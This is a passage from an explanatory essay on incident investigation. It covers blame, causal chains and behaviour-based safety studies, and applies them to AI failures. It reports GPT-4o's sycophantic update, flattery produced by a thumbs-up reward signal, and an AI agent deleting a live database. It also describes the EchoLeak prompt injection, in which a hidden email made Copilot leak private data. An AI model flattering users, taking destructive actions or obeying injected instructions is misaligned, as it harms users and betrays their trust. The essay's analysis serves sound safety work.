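HPI's figures likewise put most of the responsibility on the organisation. They attribute 80% of events to human error, and divide those events 70/30 between organisational weaknesses and individual mistakes, which works out to 56% and 24% of all events. The 80% figure has some support in nuclear power. INPO attributed three out of four significant events between 1995 and 1999 to human error, and a review for the nuclear regulator found it in 21 of 26 cases of damaged reactor fuel. The 70/30 split is harder to trace.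 The U.S. Department of Energy's endnote cites one page each from books by Charles Perrow and by Reason, and Sandia's instructors show the split on a slide without a source.

The ratio of about four latent errors to each active one is based on a count. In 35 nuclear events, researchers identified 270 errors and classed 81% as latent and 19% as active. But these are shares of errors, and the events averaged nearly eight errors each. The 70/30 split is also worded as a division of errors, so multiplying it by 80% gives a share of events only if each event has exactly one error. Even if both inputs are right, it doesn't follow that individuals cause 24% of events, because most events probably involve both kinds of error.

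Managers can misread the claim that people cause 70% to 80% of incidents. In HSE's *Behavioural safety*, a specialist reports that companies usually think of front-line staff when they hear it. He quotes the safety writer Trevor Kletz's remark that managers and designers, apparently, "are either not human or do not make errors".

Where an investigation stops also determines any such split. At the conveyor, an investigator who looks past the missing padlock to the production plan will blame the organisation. If she then asks who wrote the plan, she will reach an individual again, this time an office worker. More data won't settle which stopping point is right. HPI's stopping point is more useful because it gives the employer more to fix, but none of these percentages can show whether this technician was at fault.

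### Which individual, when an AI system fails

When an AI agent deletes a live customer database, the "individual" could be the output, the model, the user, the company that deployed the agent, or one of that company's engineers. The output is the closest equivalent of the unsafe act, but nobody can coach or discipline it. The model is the closest equivalent of the worker, because it may do the same again. The user may have asked for something dangerous, the company gave the agent permission to delete records, and the engineer may have rewritten one of the agent's instructions the night before.

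The tree applies to users, engineers and managers without changes. The employee who caused Grok's "white genocide" replies had bypassed xAI's code review. If the review was workable, this may have been a reckless violation. But it was the second unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that year. If a different person made the first, the substitution test would shift some of the blame from the employee to xAI, which had still left it possible for one person to change the live prompt.

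Step 1 of the tree is hard to apply to the model. Investigators can ask a worker what he meant to do and check his answer against what they know about him. A model's account of itself is much weaker evidence, so it is hard to establish that a model "knowingly" broke an instruction. Step 6 is also hard to apply, because the developer produced the model's behaviour by training it. Deficient training is therefore nearly always a possible explanation, and "negligent error" hardly makes sense as a verdict. The substitution test is much easier to apply because it requires only a comparison of behaviour.

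### Rerunning the situation

For a worker, the substitution test is a thought experiment. Investigators can't put 1,000 comparable technicians in front of the same jammed belt, so they ask a few colleagues to guess what they would have done. With a model, an engineer can restore the saved prompt, system prompt, documents and sampling settings, give the agent a disposable copy of the database, and run the situation 1,000 times. Reruns of the same model show how typical the failure is. The substitution test itself requires repeating the runs with other models that the company might have used for the same job, because those models are the equivalent of the worker's colleagues.

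In the first of two invented results, the agent deletes the live database in 2 of 1,000 runs, or 0.2% (95% confidence interval about 0.02% to 0.7%). The model nearly always handles this situation correctly, as the electrician presumably did. The failure looks more like a slip than a bad rule, so requiring confirmation before any deletion is probably a better response than retraining. The result doesn't justify ignoring the problem, though, because at this rate the agent would delete about 200 databases a month if customers put it in this situation 100,000 times a month.

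A low rate may also mean that the engineer failed to recreate the situation. The rate depends on accurate scoring too. If the runs are checked by a program that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about ten false alarms alongside the two real failures, so somebody has to read the flagged runs.

In the second result, the agent deletes the database in 700 of 1,000 runs. That rules out bad luck, but it doesn't show whether the trouble lies in the model or in the situation. The comparison with other models helps to separate them:

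| Failures per 1,000, this model | Failures per 1,000, comparable models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | About 700 | The situation misleads most models, perhaps because the live database has "test" in its name |
| 700 | About 2 | Something is wrong with this model, probably from its training |
| 2 | About 2 | The failure is rare in all of them, and a control has to catch it |
| 2 | About 700 | The situation is dangerous, but this model handles it unusually well |

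If the model fails 700 times and its rivals only twice, that is the strongest evidence this method can give that the individual is at fault. But the cause probably still lies in decisions that people at the developer made. If all the models fail, they may share a bad habit, since developers may train them on similar text and by similar methods. In that case, the fact that the other models also fail doesn't excuse the failure, just as the crew's habit didn't make the belt safe.

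### Blame, deterrence and fairness

Rerunning a model measures how often it fails. Even 700 failures in 1,000 runs would be a good reason to change or withdraw the model, but they can't establish that it could have known better and acted differently, which is what we claim when we blame someone.

Deterrence doesn't carry over to AI models either. An employer who disciplines a reckless technician hopes to deter other employees, but withdrawing one model doesn't frighten others into behaving better. Retraining works by changing a model's weights, not by making it fear consequences, though it may resemble punishment. Penalties can still deter users from misusing the system and engineers from bypassing reviews.

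The tree helps to protect workers from losing their pay or their job over something any colleague might have done. Nobody needs that protection when a company withdraws a model, so the company can act on weaker evidence, although customers may lose a useful service. The people involved still deserve a fair hearing. An engineer whose ambiguous instruction misled the agent should get the same substitution test as the technician, partly because staff who expect punishment tend to stop reporting problems. And if the company blames the deletion on the model, nobody might think to ask the manager who approved the agent's access to the live database why the agent needed it.

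## Finding the conditions behind the act

Clearing a worker of blame doesn't explain why he erred. HPI has a standard account of how errors arise and turn into accidents, which the U.S. Department of Energy calls the anatomy of an event. The account has five links: latent organisational weaknesses, error precursors, flawed controls, an initiating action and the event itself.

Suppose an operator at a chemical plant has to drain a tank of rinse water, as he does every week. The tank's valve is beside an identical one for the neighbouring tank, which holds caustic solution. He opens the wrong valve, and 400 litres of the solution pour out. A low wall around the tanks should hold any spill, but its drain plug is missing and some of the solution runs into a river.

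The chain begins with latent organisational weaknesses, and this plant had two. In the spring, painters had taken off the valve labels and not put them back. Their work order did not include that step because the maintenance managers had written the standard order for offices. The managers had also dropped the monthly inspection of the wall to save money.

The painting order left the operator without labels, which was an error precursor, and the cancelled inspection left the wall flawed as a control. The initiating action was opening the wrong valve. Most initiating actions are errors, but some are violations, and a few are correct, as when an operator follows a written procedure that names the wrong valve.

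The department uses the word "event" only for unwanted changes that exceed a set threshold, so a few spilled drops might not count, but a polluted river would. Breaking any link in the causal chain might have prevented this event. The operator would probably have opened the right valve if the valves had been labeled, and even if he had still opened the wrong one, having the plug in place would have kept the spill inside the wall.

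### Error precursors

The department sorts error precursors into four groups:

| Group | Examples | At the valves |
|---|---|---|
| Task demands | Time pressure, heavy workload, several tasks at once, unclear responsibilities | The operator is late for the shift handover |
| Work environment | Interruptions, departures from routine, confusing controls | The valves look the same, and a colleague calls him on the radio |
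| Individual capabilities | Unfamiliarity with the task, lack of knowledge, fatigue | He is on his sixth night shift in a row |
| Human nature | Stress, habit, assumptions, overconfidence, limited short-term memory | On most tanks the left-hand valve is the one for rinse water, so he reaches left |

The lists come from INPO's database of events and from reference works on human error. In one of the department's own examples, which is close to the valve case, an operator turned the switch for a pump instead of the one for a valve. The two switches had identical pistol grips less than an inch apart, he was checking several alarms at that moment, and he had done the same job several times that shift.

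A precursor matters only in combination with an action. Poor lighting in a corridor does no harm until somebody has to read a label there. Some organisations therefore give workers a laminated card of common precursors to review before a job.

The lists are less conclusive after an accident. The full version has more than 80 entries, including boredom, low self-esteem and the "sugar cycle" after a meal. An investigator could find several in almost any job, even ones that went well, so finding them doesn't prove they caused the error.

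### Barriers, changes and a chart

Investigators have more systematic ways to look for causes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) explains several of them, using the example of an accident in which a worker digging indoors with a jackhammer struck a 13,200-volt cable.

In a barrier analysis, investigators list everything that should have kept the hazard away from the worker. For each barrier, they ask how it performed, why it failed and how the failure affected the accident. One barrier was the engineering drawings, but the workers had only preliminary ones, which didn't show the cable. Another was a permit for indoor excavation, but neither the planner nor the pipefitters knew they needed one. A third was protective equipment. In its table, the department first writes that the worker "did not elect" to wear any, then adds in the next column that nobody had required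 any for jackhammering. An investigator who stopped at the first entry would have blamed the worker for a gap in the planning.

In a change analysis, investigators compare the accident with a time when the same work went without incident. They ask what was different, when and where it happened, who was involved and how managers controlled the work. In the cable accident, a group that normally gave environmental support had taken over the design and removed the safety review.

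Change analysis helps to sort through the long list of precursors. The operator had drained his tank every week for three years, often late and often at night. The labels had only recently gone missing, so their absence deserves more suspicion than his tiredness. But a condition can contribute to an accident without having changed. The two valves had looked the same since the plant opened, so a change analysis would miss their resemblance. A barrier analysis should catch it, because it involves asking what stops anyone from opening the caustic valve by mistake, and at this plant nothing did.

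An events and causal factors chart combines the results. Investigators draw events as rectangles in chronological order from left to right, and conditions as ovals above the events they affected. They give a dashed outline to anything they assume but haven't confirmed. Otherwise, a guess from the first day can easily be mistaken for a fact in the final report.

The department also gives each type of cause a code, so that sites can compare accidents. The operator's error is coded as a correct action on the wrong object, which is more likely when the objects are similar and close together. Analysts are supposed to pair a code for human performance with one from another branch of the list, such as controls that look the same or poor labelling, so "operator error" should not be the whole entry.

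### How far to look and when to stop

The plant now knows why two valves had no labels, but the painters may have left others unlabeled. The department uses "extent of the condition" to mean how widespread such a problem is, and it wants the effort put into an analysis to depend on that extent as well as on how serious the consequences were or could have been. The plant should check everywhere the painters worked. If 60 of 200 valves there have no labels, relabeling only the first two will hardly reduce the risk. The plant should also look for identical valves side by side, even if they still have labels.

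Investigators could go on asking for causes forever. One popular method is to ask "why" about five times:

1. **Why did the caustic solution escape?** The operator opened the wrong valve.
2. **Why did he open it?** It looked like the right one and had no label.
3. **Why had it no label?** The painters took it off and didn't replace it.
4. **Why didn't they replace it?** Their work order didn't mention labels.
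5. **Why not?** The maintenance managers had written it for offices.

Under this method, an investigator stops when the next question becomes hard to answer. The department accepts the method for minor problems but prefers others for finding root causes. The method's drawbacks are that the stopping point depends on what the investigator knows and that a single line of questions can miss whole branches of causes. The questions here never reveal that a plug was missing that would have kept the solution out of the river.

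The department's definitions give better stopping points. An apparent cause is the most probable explanation that local management can do something about. A root cause is one whose correction would prevent the same or similar incidents. After a small spill inside the wall, the plant could stop at the painting order and rewrite it, but if the spill polluted a river, it should go on to ask why managers change work orders and cancel inspections without consulting the operators. Asking why beyond that point gives answers too general to use, such as that companies want to save money.

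### Tracing an AI agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods investigators use for human error to AI agents, and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups.

System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as how the user described it, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are the faults closest to the harm. An agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to label observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

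For the agent that deleted a live customer database, training that rewarded speed would be a system factor. The permission to delete records and a live database with "test" in its name would be contextual factors. The cognitive error could be one of understanding, if the agent mistook the live database for the test one, or of decision-making, if it identified the database correctly and deleted it anyway.

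For all three groups, investigators need the prompts, outputs and other records that the company saved during containment. For system factors, they also need the scaffolding logs and the developer's change logs, which should list the data and methods behind each new version. For contextual factors, they need to know each tool's permissions, any errors it produced and its state before and after. For cognitive errors, they need the agent's reasoning trace (the text that some models produce while working through a task), if there is one. The trace can also help with the other two groups, but like a model's other accounts of itself, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

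The three groups partly match HPI's chain. A cognitive error is close to an initiating action, and most contextual factors are error precursors. System factors can be precursors, such as a confusing system prompt, or flawed controls, such as scaffolding that fails to catch a malicious instruction. But none of the groups covers the organisation. An investigator using only these groups would learn that the agent had too much access, but not who had granted it or why. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by calling for companies to keep records of approvals, safeguards, oversight and changes made after release.

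### What outsiders can't see

The developer and the company that deployed the agent hold most of these records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Outsiders can tell from public information that the scaffolding didn't block the email, but not whether the model took the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed it anyway. The two faults might need different remedies. Outsiders also can't judge how good Microsoft's fix was without the logs, the reasoning traces and documentation of the defences.

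Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. One lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks. An investigator with internal records might have been able to tell whether the company's instructions to its human raters had skewed the training.

Sometimes the developer can't see much either. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers opt out of data storage altogether. Users may also be the only ones who know what permissions they gave an agent. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Users therefore often notice the harm first, though they have almost none of the evidence about its cause.

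### GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025

OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of one of its own failures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post-mortem, appeared the week OpenAI rolled the update back, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Willison, the programmer who also wrote about Grok, called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

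Besides paying compliments, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and it wrote some that celebrated hunger.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

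The explanation lies mainly in how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI decides which answers to reward by scoring them on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A made-up example shows how adding a thumbs-up signal can change which answer training favours. A user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the two signals have equal weight, the honest answer gets 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours flattery. It does so whenever the thumbs-up signal has more than 37.5% of the weight.

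OpenAI's real weights aren't public, but its explanation follows this pattern. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have" played a part. Ezell and colleagues, who classify the failure as a system factor, point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI.

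The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, which its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the update had trained the model partly on what users like, which would probably help it do well in such a test.

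The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The findings and the promised remedies can be sorted into HPI's chain:

| Link | What OpenAI found | What it did or promised |
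|---|---|---|
| Latent organisational weakness | Its review of general behaviour was less formal than its review of recognised safety risks, and its research on emotional reliance hadn't reached release testing | Allow behaviour problems to block a launch, even when the numbers look good |
| Error precursor | The new reward signal and other changes weakened the restraint on flattery | Give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback |
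| Flawed control | It had no release test for sycophancy, its A/B test didn't measure it, and the testers' doubts didn't stop the launch | Add sycophancy tests, improve A/B tests, value hands-on testing more and sometimes let volunteers try a model first |
| Initiating action | The model flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas | Steer it away from sycophancy through training and system prompts |
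| Event | Users received such answers for several days | Change the prompt and roll back the update |

The decision to release the update is better classed as a flawed control than as the initiating action, because the purpose of a release decision is to keep a bad model away from users. It could also count as the initiating action, since people made it and the harm followed.

Most of the promised changes concern controls, and they are sensible. In particular, the commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence addresses the decision that went wrong. OpenAI also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. The plans for training are vaguer. The second post doesn't mention whether OpenAI kept the thumbs-up signal, and if it did, the tests will have to catch whatever that signal encourages.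 In the first post, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities, which won't protect users who want flattery, though it may suit those who dislike it.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such updates, it often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. Earlier combinations may have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, but OpenAI did not report checking for this in either post.

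### Hindsight and convenient causes

One objection to all these methods is that they produce a tidy story after the fact. An investigator who knows that the solution reached the river can describe the painters, the labels and the plug as if they had made the spill predictable. She can easily leave out the many other faults at the plant that had no consequences.

She may also favour causes that her employer knows how to fix. The department builds this preference into its definition of an apparent cause. It also removed its examples of corrective actions from the 2024 standard, reasoning that an analyst who struggles to think of one has probably not found an actionable cause. This is practical, but it can lead analysts to overlook a real cause because it is hard to fix. *Causal Analysis* (Hobbs, 2024), a presentation by one of the standard's writers, lists the most common responses as revising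 the procedure, retraining the workers and increasing supervision. Hobbs suggests that companies may choose these because "we don't really know what to fix".

The objection is a reason to test the story, but not to stop looking for causes. The department has already retired two cause codes that encouraged judgment in hindsight, one for inadequate checking of one's own work and one for ignoring signs to stop. It wants investigators to establish what each person knew at the time, what they were trying to do and what they were paying attention to. Comparing the accident with uneventful weeks also helps. If missing labels matter, the plant should find more near misses at unlabelled valves than at labelled ones.

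OpenAI's account needs the same kind of test. The testers' doubts look important in hindsight, but the posts don't show how often testers had similar doubts before launches that went well. If they usually had such doubts, the doubts were weak evidence of a problem, and a rule to act on every one would block most updates. OpenAI could test its explanation of the training failure by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal and measuring how much sycophancy remains. Neither post reports such an experiment. It would be expensive, but the chemical plant has no equivalent option because it can't rerun the spill.

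The preference for convenient causes is harder to remove, because organisations investigate to fix something. Investigators can at least record causes they have no remedy for. At OpenAI, these might include commercial pressure to release updates quickly, which neither post discusses.

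## Correcting people's behaviour through observation and feedback

Sometimes an investigation shows that a worker could easily have done the job safely but didn't. There may then be no working condition worth changing, and the effect of a reprimand soon fades. Behaviour-based safety (BBS) is the most developed method for changing such behaviour and keeping it changed.

### From injury reports to a score

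Suppose the warehouse with the broken lift starts a BBS programme. A committee of workers and managers reads three years of injury reports and picks out the behaviours that recur, such as going downstairs without holding the rail. It then defines each behaviour precisely enough that two people watching the same worker would record the same thing. For example, it writes "keeps one hand on the rail from the first step to the last" rather than "takes care on the stairs".

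Trained observers, usually fellow workers, then watch people at work and mark each behaviour on a checklist as safe or at risk. For the first few weeks they keep the results to themselves, which gives the committee a baseline. The usual score is the percentage safe:

Percentage safe = safe observations ÷ (safe + at-risk observations) × 100

If workers hold the handrail on 140 of 200 trips, they score 70%. After the baseline period, observers tell each worker on the spot what he did well and what put him at risk. The committee posts the weekly score on a chart and may set a target. If workers then hold the handrail more often, the feedback has reinforced the behaviour in the technical sense. Observers normally leave names off the forms, because workers who fear discipline will work safely only while someone is watching.

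A committee can raise its safety score without making anyone safer by adding checks that workers already pass. Suppose observers see workers hold the handrail on 140 of 200 trips, a score of 70%. If they also check 200 times for safety boots and everyone is wearing them, the combined score is 85% (340 of 400). Adding 200 checks for high-visibility vests, which everyone also wears, raises it to 90% (540 of 600), although workers still hold the rail on only 70% of trips. The committee should therefore track each behaviour separately and compare totals only while the checklist stays the same.

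### What prompts the act and what rewards it

Before relying on feedback, the committee needs to know why people take the risk. Practitioners use antecedent-behaviour-consequence analysis for this. The antecedent is whatever prompts the behaviour, and the consequence is what follows it and makes it more or less likely to recur. In an example from *Behavioral Safety Interventions* (Cooper, 2009), equipment is unavailable (antecedent), so a worker improvises a tool (behaviour) and saves time (consequence).

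A broken lift and a pile of boxes prompt a worker to carry a large load on the stairs in both arms. This saves her time on every trip, and she may never fall. Behaviour analysts expect a small reward that is immediate and certain to outweigh a serious harm that is distant and unlikely, which is one reason warnings about accidents change behaviour so little. Feedback adds another immediate consequence, but the time saved will probably outweigh it if she has 40 boxes to move before lunch. Repairing the lift removes the antecedent, so she no longer has a reason to carry the boxes on the stairs.

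Observers therefore have to find out whether the worker can choose the safe behaviour or the job prevents it. They can ask Krause's question about what stands in the way, then classify the safe behaviour as enabled, difficult or non-enabled. They should also check the worker's answer, for instance by timing the job when someone does it safely.

Comparing scores between shifts also helps identify the cause. If workers on every shift fail to hold the rail, the cause is probably in the job, as it was for the conveyor crew who skipped the lockout. If the night shift holds the rail on 95% of trips and the day shift on 40%, with the same stairs and loads, feedback to the day shift makes sense. When the job is the obstacle, the observer should report the problem, such as a missing handrail, to the committee, because praise won't fix it.

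### The bakery experiment

The bakery study that helped to found behaviour-based safety (BBS) is still one of its better-controlled tests. In *A behavioral approach to occupational safety*, Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978) observed workers in two departments over 25 weeks. They explained the safe practices, showed workers what these looked like, and then gave frequent feedback. They introduced the programme in one department before the other, a method called a multiple-baseline design. If something else had caused the improvement, such as a speech by the plant manager, both departments would probably have improved at the same time.

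Safe performance rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other. When the researchers stopped the programme, the scores dropped to 71% and 72%. The drop is better evidence than the rise that the feedback worked, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have come and gone with it. Observers had also recorded behaviour during the baseline, so the workers weren't simply reacting to being watched.

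But the drop also shows that the workers hadn't formed lasting habits, so anyone who starts such a programme should expect to keep funding it. Komaki and colleagues report that the company later continued the programme and that its injury frequency kept falling. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment on behaviour.

### Fewer injuries, according to the advocates

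Geller (2001), a leading advocate of BBS, considers the evidence for its success solid and cites five literature reviews. In one, from 2000, the reviewers found 83 evaluations with numerical data, but only 33 reported what happened to injuries, and the reviewers counted a reduction in 32 of those.

The count of 32 successes out of 33 is less impressive in detail. The reviewers' table marks two of the results as non-significant, though both came from shipyard poster campaigns, which hardly tested BBS. Another entry is a 46% fall in absenteeism, not injuries. The reviewers also admit that companies and journals may have left disappointing results unpublished. If so, such a count would be unsurprising even if the method often failed.

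The best-known figures come from a 1999 study by Krause and his colleagues. They followed 73 sites for up to five years and found injuries 26% below the baseline in the first year and 69% below it by the fifth. Krause calls the evaluation rigorous and says the results were equally good at union and non-union sites.

"Up to five years" matters because the fifth-year average may not cover the same sites as the first-year average. Suppose 40 sites cut injuries by 70% and keep the programme, while the other 33 cut them by 10% and drop it. The average reduction rises from 43% to 70% when the 33 sites leave, although no site has improved. The 69% therefore shows what a typical company would achieve only if the sites that stopped reporting did about as well as the others.

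The study also compared each site only with its own past, not with similar sites that had no programme. Krause argues that a multiple-baseline design, in which sites start the programme at different dates, makes up for this. The different dates help to rule out a general fall in injuries across industry, but not regression to the mean. A company is more likely to buy a safety programme after an unusually bad year, and such a year tends to be followed by a better one. A company that has just decided to take safety seriously may also replace its worst equipment, which could itself reduce injuries. Krause also had a financial interest in the result through his firm, Behavioral Science Technology (BST).

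Cooper, who also runs a BBS consultancy, tried to find out which designs work best. He started with 106 articles and kept 17 studies that reported both behaviour and injuries in enough detail. To combine them, he used a standard measure of effect size:

d = (mean before − mean after) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much the scores vary around their mean. Researchers usually call a d of more than 0.8 large, and Cooper found an average d of 5.21 for injuries. If monthly injury rates followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would mean that almost every month after the programme had a lower rate than almost every month before it. Injuries at most workplaces are far too erratic for that, so the figure should not be taken at face value.

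His comparisons between designs are more useful, though some rest on very few studies. Daily observation was associated with large reductions in injuries, but weekly observation was not associated with any statistically significant reduction. This is a concern because, according to his survey, about 47% of programmes observe weekly. Targets that workers helped set worked better than targets set by managers. These studies mostly compare BBS with no BBS, while a later Campbell review compares different kinds of safety intervention.

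### Amtrak in Chicago

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, tried BBS at its Chicago terminal from May 2001 to September 2002. BST ran the project, the federal railway regulator sponsored it, and Ranney, Nelson and Coplen (2005) evaluated it in *The Efficacy of Behavior-based Safety in the U.S. Railroad Industry*. The evaluators worked for a government research centre, the RAND Corporation and the regulator, so they had less to gain from a good result than a vendor would, although the regulator was testing its own programme.

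The programme was meant to change conditions as well as behaviour. Workers would observe colleagues, give feedback and ask about barriers to safe work. A committee of workers, managers and safety professionals would then remove them. Ranney and colleagues call these steps corrective actions, using the term in its wider sense.

Nine months after the start, Amtrak began company-wide layoffs. Data from one of the two departments, Mail and Express, became so unreliable that the evaluators dropped it and reported only on Station Services, whose staff look after passengers boarding and leaving trains.

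| Measure | Plan or baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per month | 240 | 36 on average |
| Corrective actions on barriers | 8 | 3 |
| Safe behaviours and conditions | 87% | 94% |
| Injury rate | Rate before the project | No discernible change |

The three completed corrective actions, which dealt with lifting, pinch points and vehicle inspections, had mixed effects on the behaviours they targeted. Behaviours that depended on feedback alone improved more consistently. Ranney and colleagues conclude that feedback worked better than the corrective actions, but the comparison was hardly fair, because managers had little experience with such actions and gave them little support.

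The rise to 94% is also uncertain. The evaluators had collected the baseline about a year earlier, and the layoffs kept them from running the usual checks on whether different observers scored the same behaviour alike. Some of the seven-point rise could come from more lenient observers.

The evaluators had monthly injury data for 69 months before the project, 12 during it and 13 afterwards, and they used other Amtrak departments in Chicago for comparison. They found no discernible difference in the injury rate. The rate did vary less from month to month during the project, which they suggest could mean that managers were paying attention to safety consistently, rather than only after a bad month. But their test for the change in variation assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and injury counts that are usually zero, one or two a month don't fit that assumption, so I would not rely much on that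 result.

The layoffs make the lack of change in injuries hard to interpret. Senior workers took over junior workers' jobs and did unfamiliar tasks, which may have caused injuries that cancelled out any benefit from the programme. Amtrak also laid off safety staff, and the committee members were worried about their own jobs. Workers may also have become more willing to report injuries, which would hide an improvement.

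Even without layoffs, a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. At about one injury a month, preventing a quarter of injuries would have cut a year's total from 12 to nine. Chance alone typically moves a count of 12 up or down by three or four (√12 ≈ 3.5). The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect from a programme run at about 15% of its planned strength, but it is weak evidence about what a full programme would do.

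A second attempt ran from October 2003 to March 2005. It had a full-time facilitator, and all employees were given eight hours of training in December 2004. Managers also drew up a checklist of their own tasks. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Behavior-Based Safety at Amtrak-Chicago Associated with Reduced Injuries and Costs* (2007) compares the 12 months before the training with the 12 months after it. The injury rate fell by 80%, from 12.68 to 2.59 per 200,000 hours worked.

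The lower rate represents three injuries, against about 14 the year before, and the second attempt had no comparison group. The analysts also found that months with more feedback tended to have fewer injuries two months later, but they had tried several time lags and picked the one with the strongest correlation. That correlation, −0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation. These results make a real benefit more plausible, but they don't establish that it was anywhere near 80%.

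Later accounts were less cautious. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Clear Signal for Action (CSA)*, a web page about the programme, credits it with cutting injuries by 80% across three railway pilots, including one in Chicago. Amtrak extended the method to the whole company in 2009, and by 2014 its recorded injury rate was 78% higher. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluating Amtrak's Safe-2-Safer* (2017) attributes some or possibly all of the increase to fuller reporting, and notes that it began ten months before the first peer observations. Amtrak's company-wide figures therefore neither show that BBS failed nor support the claims made for the pilots.

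### Macondo and what observers can't see

Critics of BBS worry more about what the programmes leave out than about the size of these effects. One such omission is the rare, severe risks in HSE's "boots not leaks" warning. HSE also quotes Andrew Hopkins, an expert witness in the inquiry into the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, who argued that the right mindset doesn't protect workers from hazards they don't know about.

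The most prominent case is the blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010. Transocean, which owned the rig, required everyone on board to fill in an observation card each day under a programme called START. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that some crew members hesitated to write cards because they had seen people disciplined or fired over them. It also reports that the daily quota produced pointless observations that obscured real concerns, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards.

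The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's more basic criticism is that workers wrote about what they could easily see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, and the state of the well was harder to see. On the day of the blowout, the crew had to interpret conflicting pressure readings from two pipes, and cards about safety glasses would not have helped them do that.

The safety part of Transocean senior managers' bonuses also included no measure of major hazards. It depended on injury rates, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. For 2010, the year of the blowout, the formula produced a safety payout of 115% of target, which the board committee cut to 67.4% because of the deaths.

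None of this proves that the cards distracted anyone from the well. START was also hardly BBS by Krause's standards, since he objects to programmes aimed at discipline. That is a fair reply to the complaints about firings and quotas, but if every failed programme is dismissed as not real BBS, no failure can ever count against the method. The reply also doesn't address the point about visibility, which applies to well-run programmes too, because a committee that chooses behaviours from past injury reports won't find a blowout in them unless the rig has already had one.

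Occupational Health & Safety's *What the CSB Got Wrong* (2012), a response to the board's earlier criticism, offers a better defence. It argues that workers who know how to stop a colleague, or a whole team, without making them defensive can also help to prevent catastrophes. This is true of dangers that somebody on the spot recognises, but only if workers trust managers to back them, and on the Deepwater Horizon some clearly didn't.

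A committee can partly address the problem by adding behaviours that matter for major hazards, such as testing an alarm or giving a full handover. It can also include managers. Cooper describes programmes in which managers monitor their own conduct, such as whether they have reviewed and completed the repairs they promised. Observing behaviour won't reveal a corroding pipe or a flawed design, so these still need engineers and inspections.

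### When to correct the individual

HSE's advice to make the workplace safe first is demanding because it includes adequate staffing, accurate procedures and proper training. That is reasonable for a refinery considering buying a large programme, but stricter than necessary for a warehouse, where a supervisor can ask people to hold a sound handrail while someone else is still rewriting the procedures.

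Individual correction makes sense when the safe way is available, takes little extra effort and most colleagues already manage it. The behaviour should also be visible and frequent enough for regular feedback, and someone has to keep giving that feedback, as the bakery case showed. When the safe way is difficult, coaching can help until the problem is fixed, if managers allow the extra time it takes.

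The Chicago programme cost $127,000 a year and the average injury there cost $35,000, so the programme had to prevent about four injuries a year to break even financially. A small workplace with two injuries a year would do better with a few informal conversations.

Whether feedback is enough also depends on how much harm one lapse can do. After feedback, workers in one of the bakery's departments were still at risk in 4% of observations. If warehouse workers did as well on 500 trips a week, they would still go down the stairs 20 times without holding the rail. A company can probably accept that on a short, dry staircase. If each lapse instead opened a valve that could poison a town, the company would need to lock the valve, however good the coaching was.

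## Correcting a model's behaviour with patches

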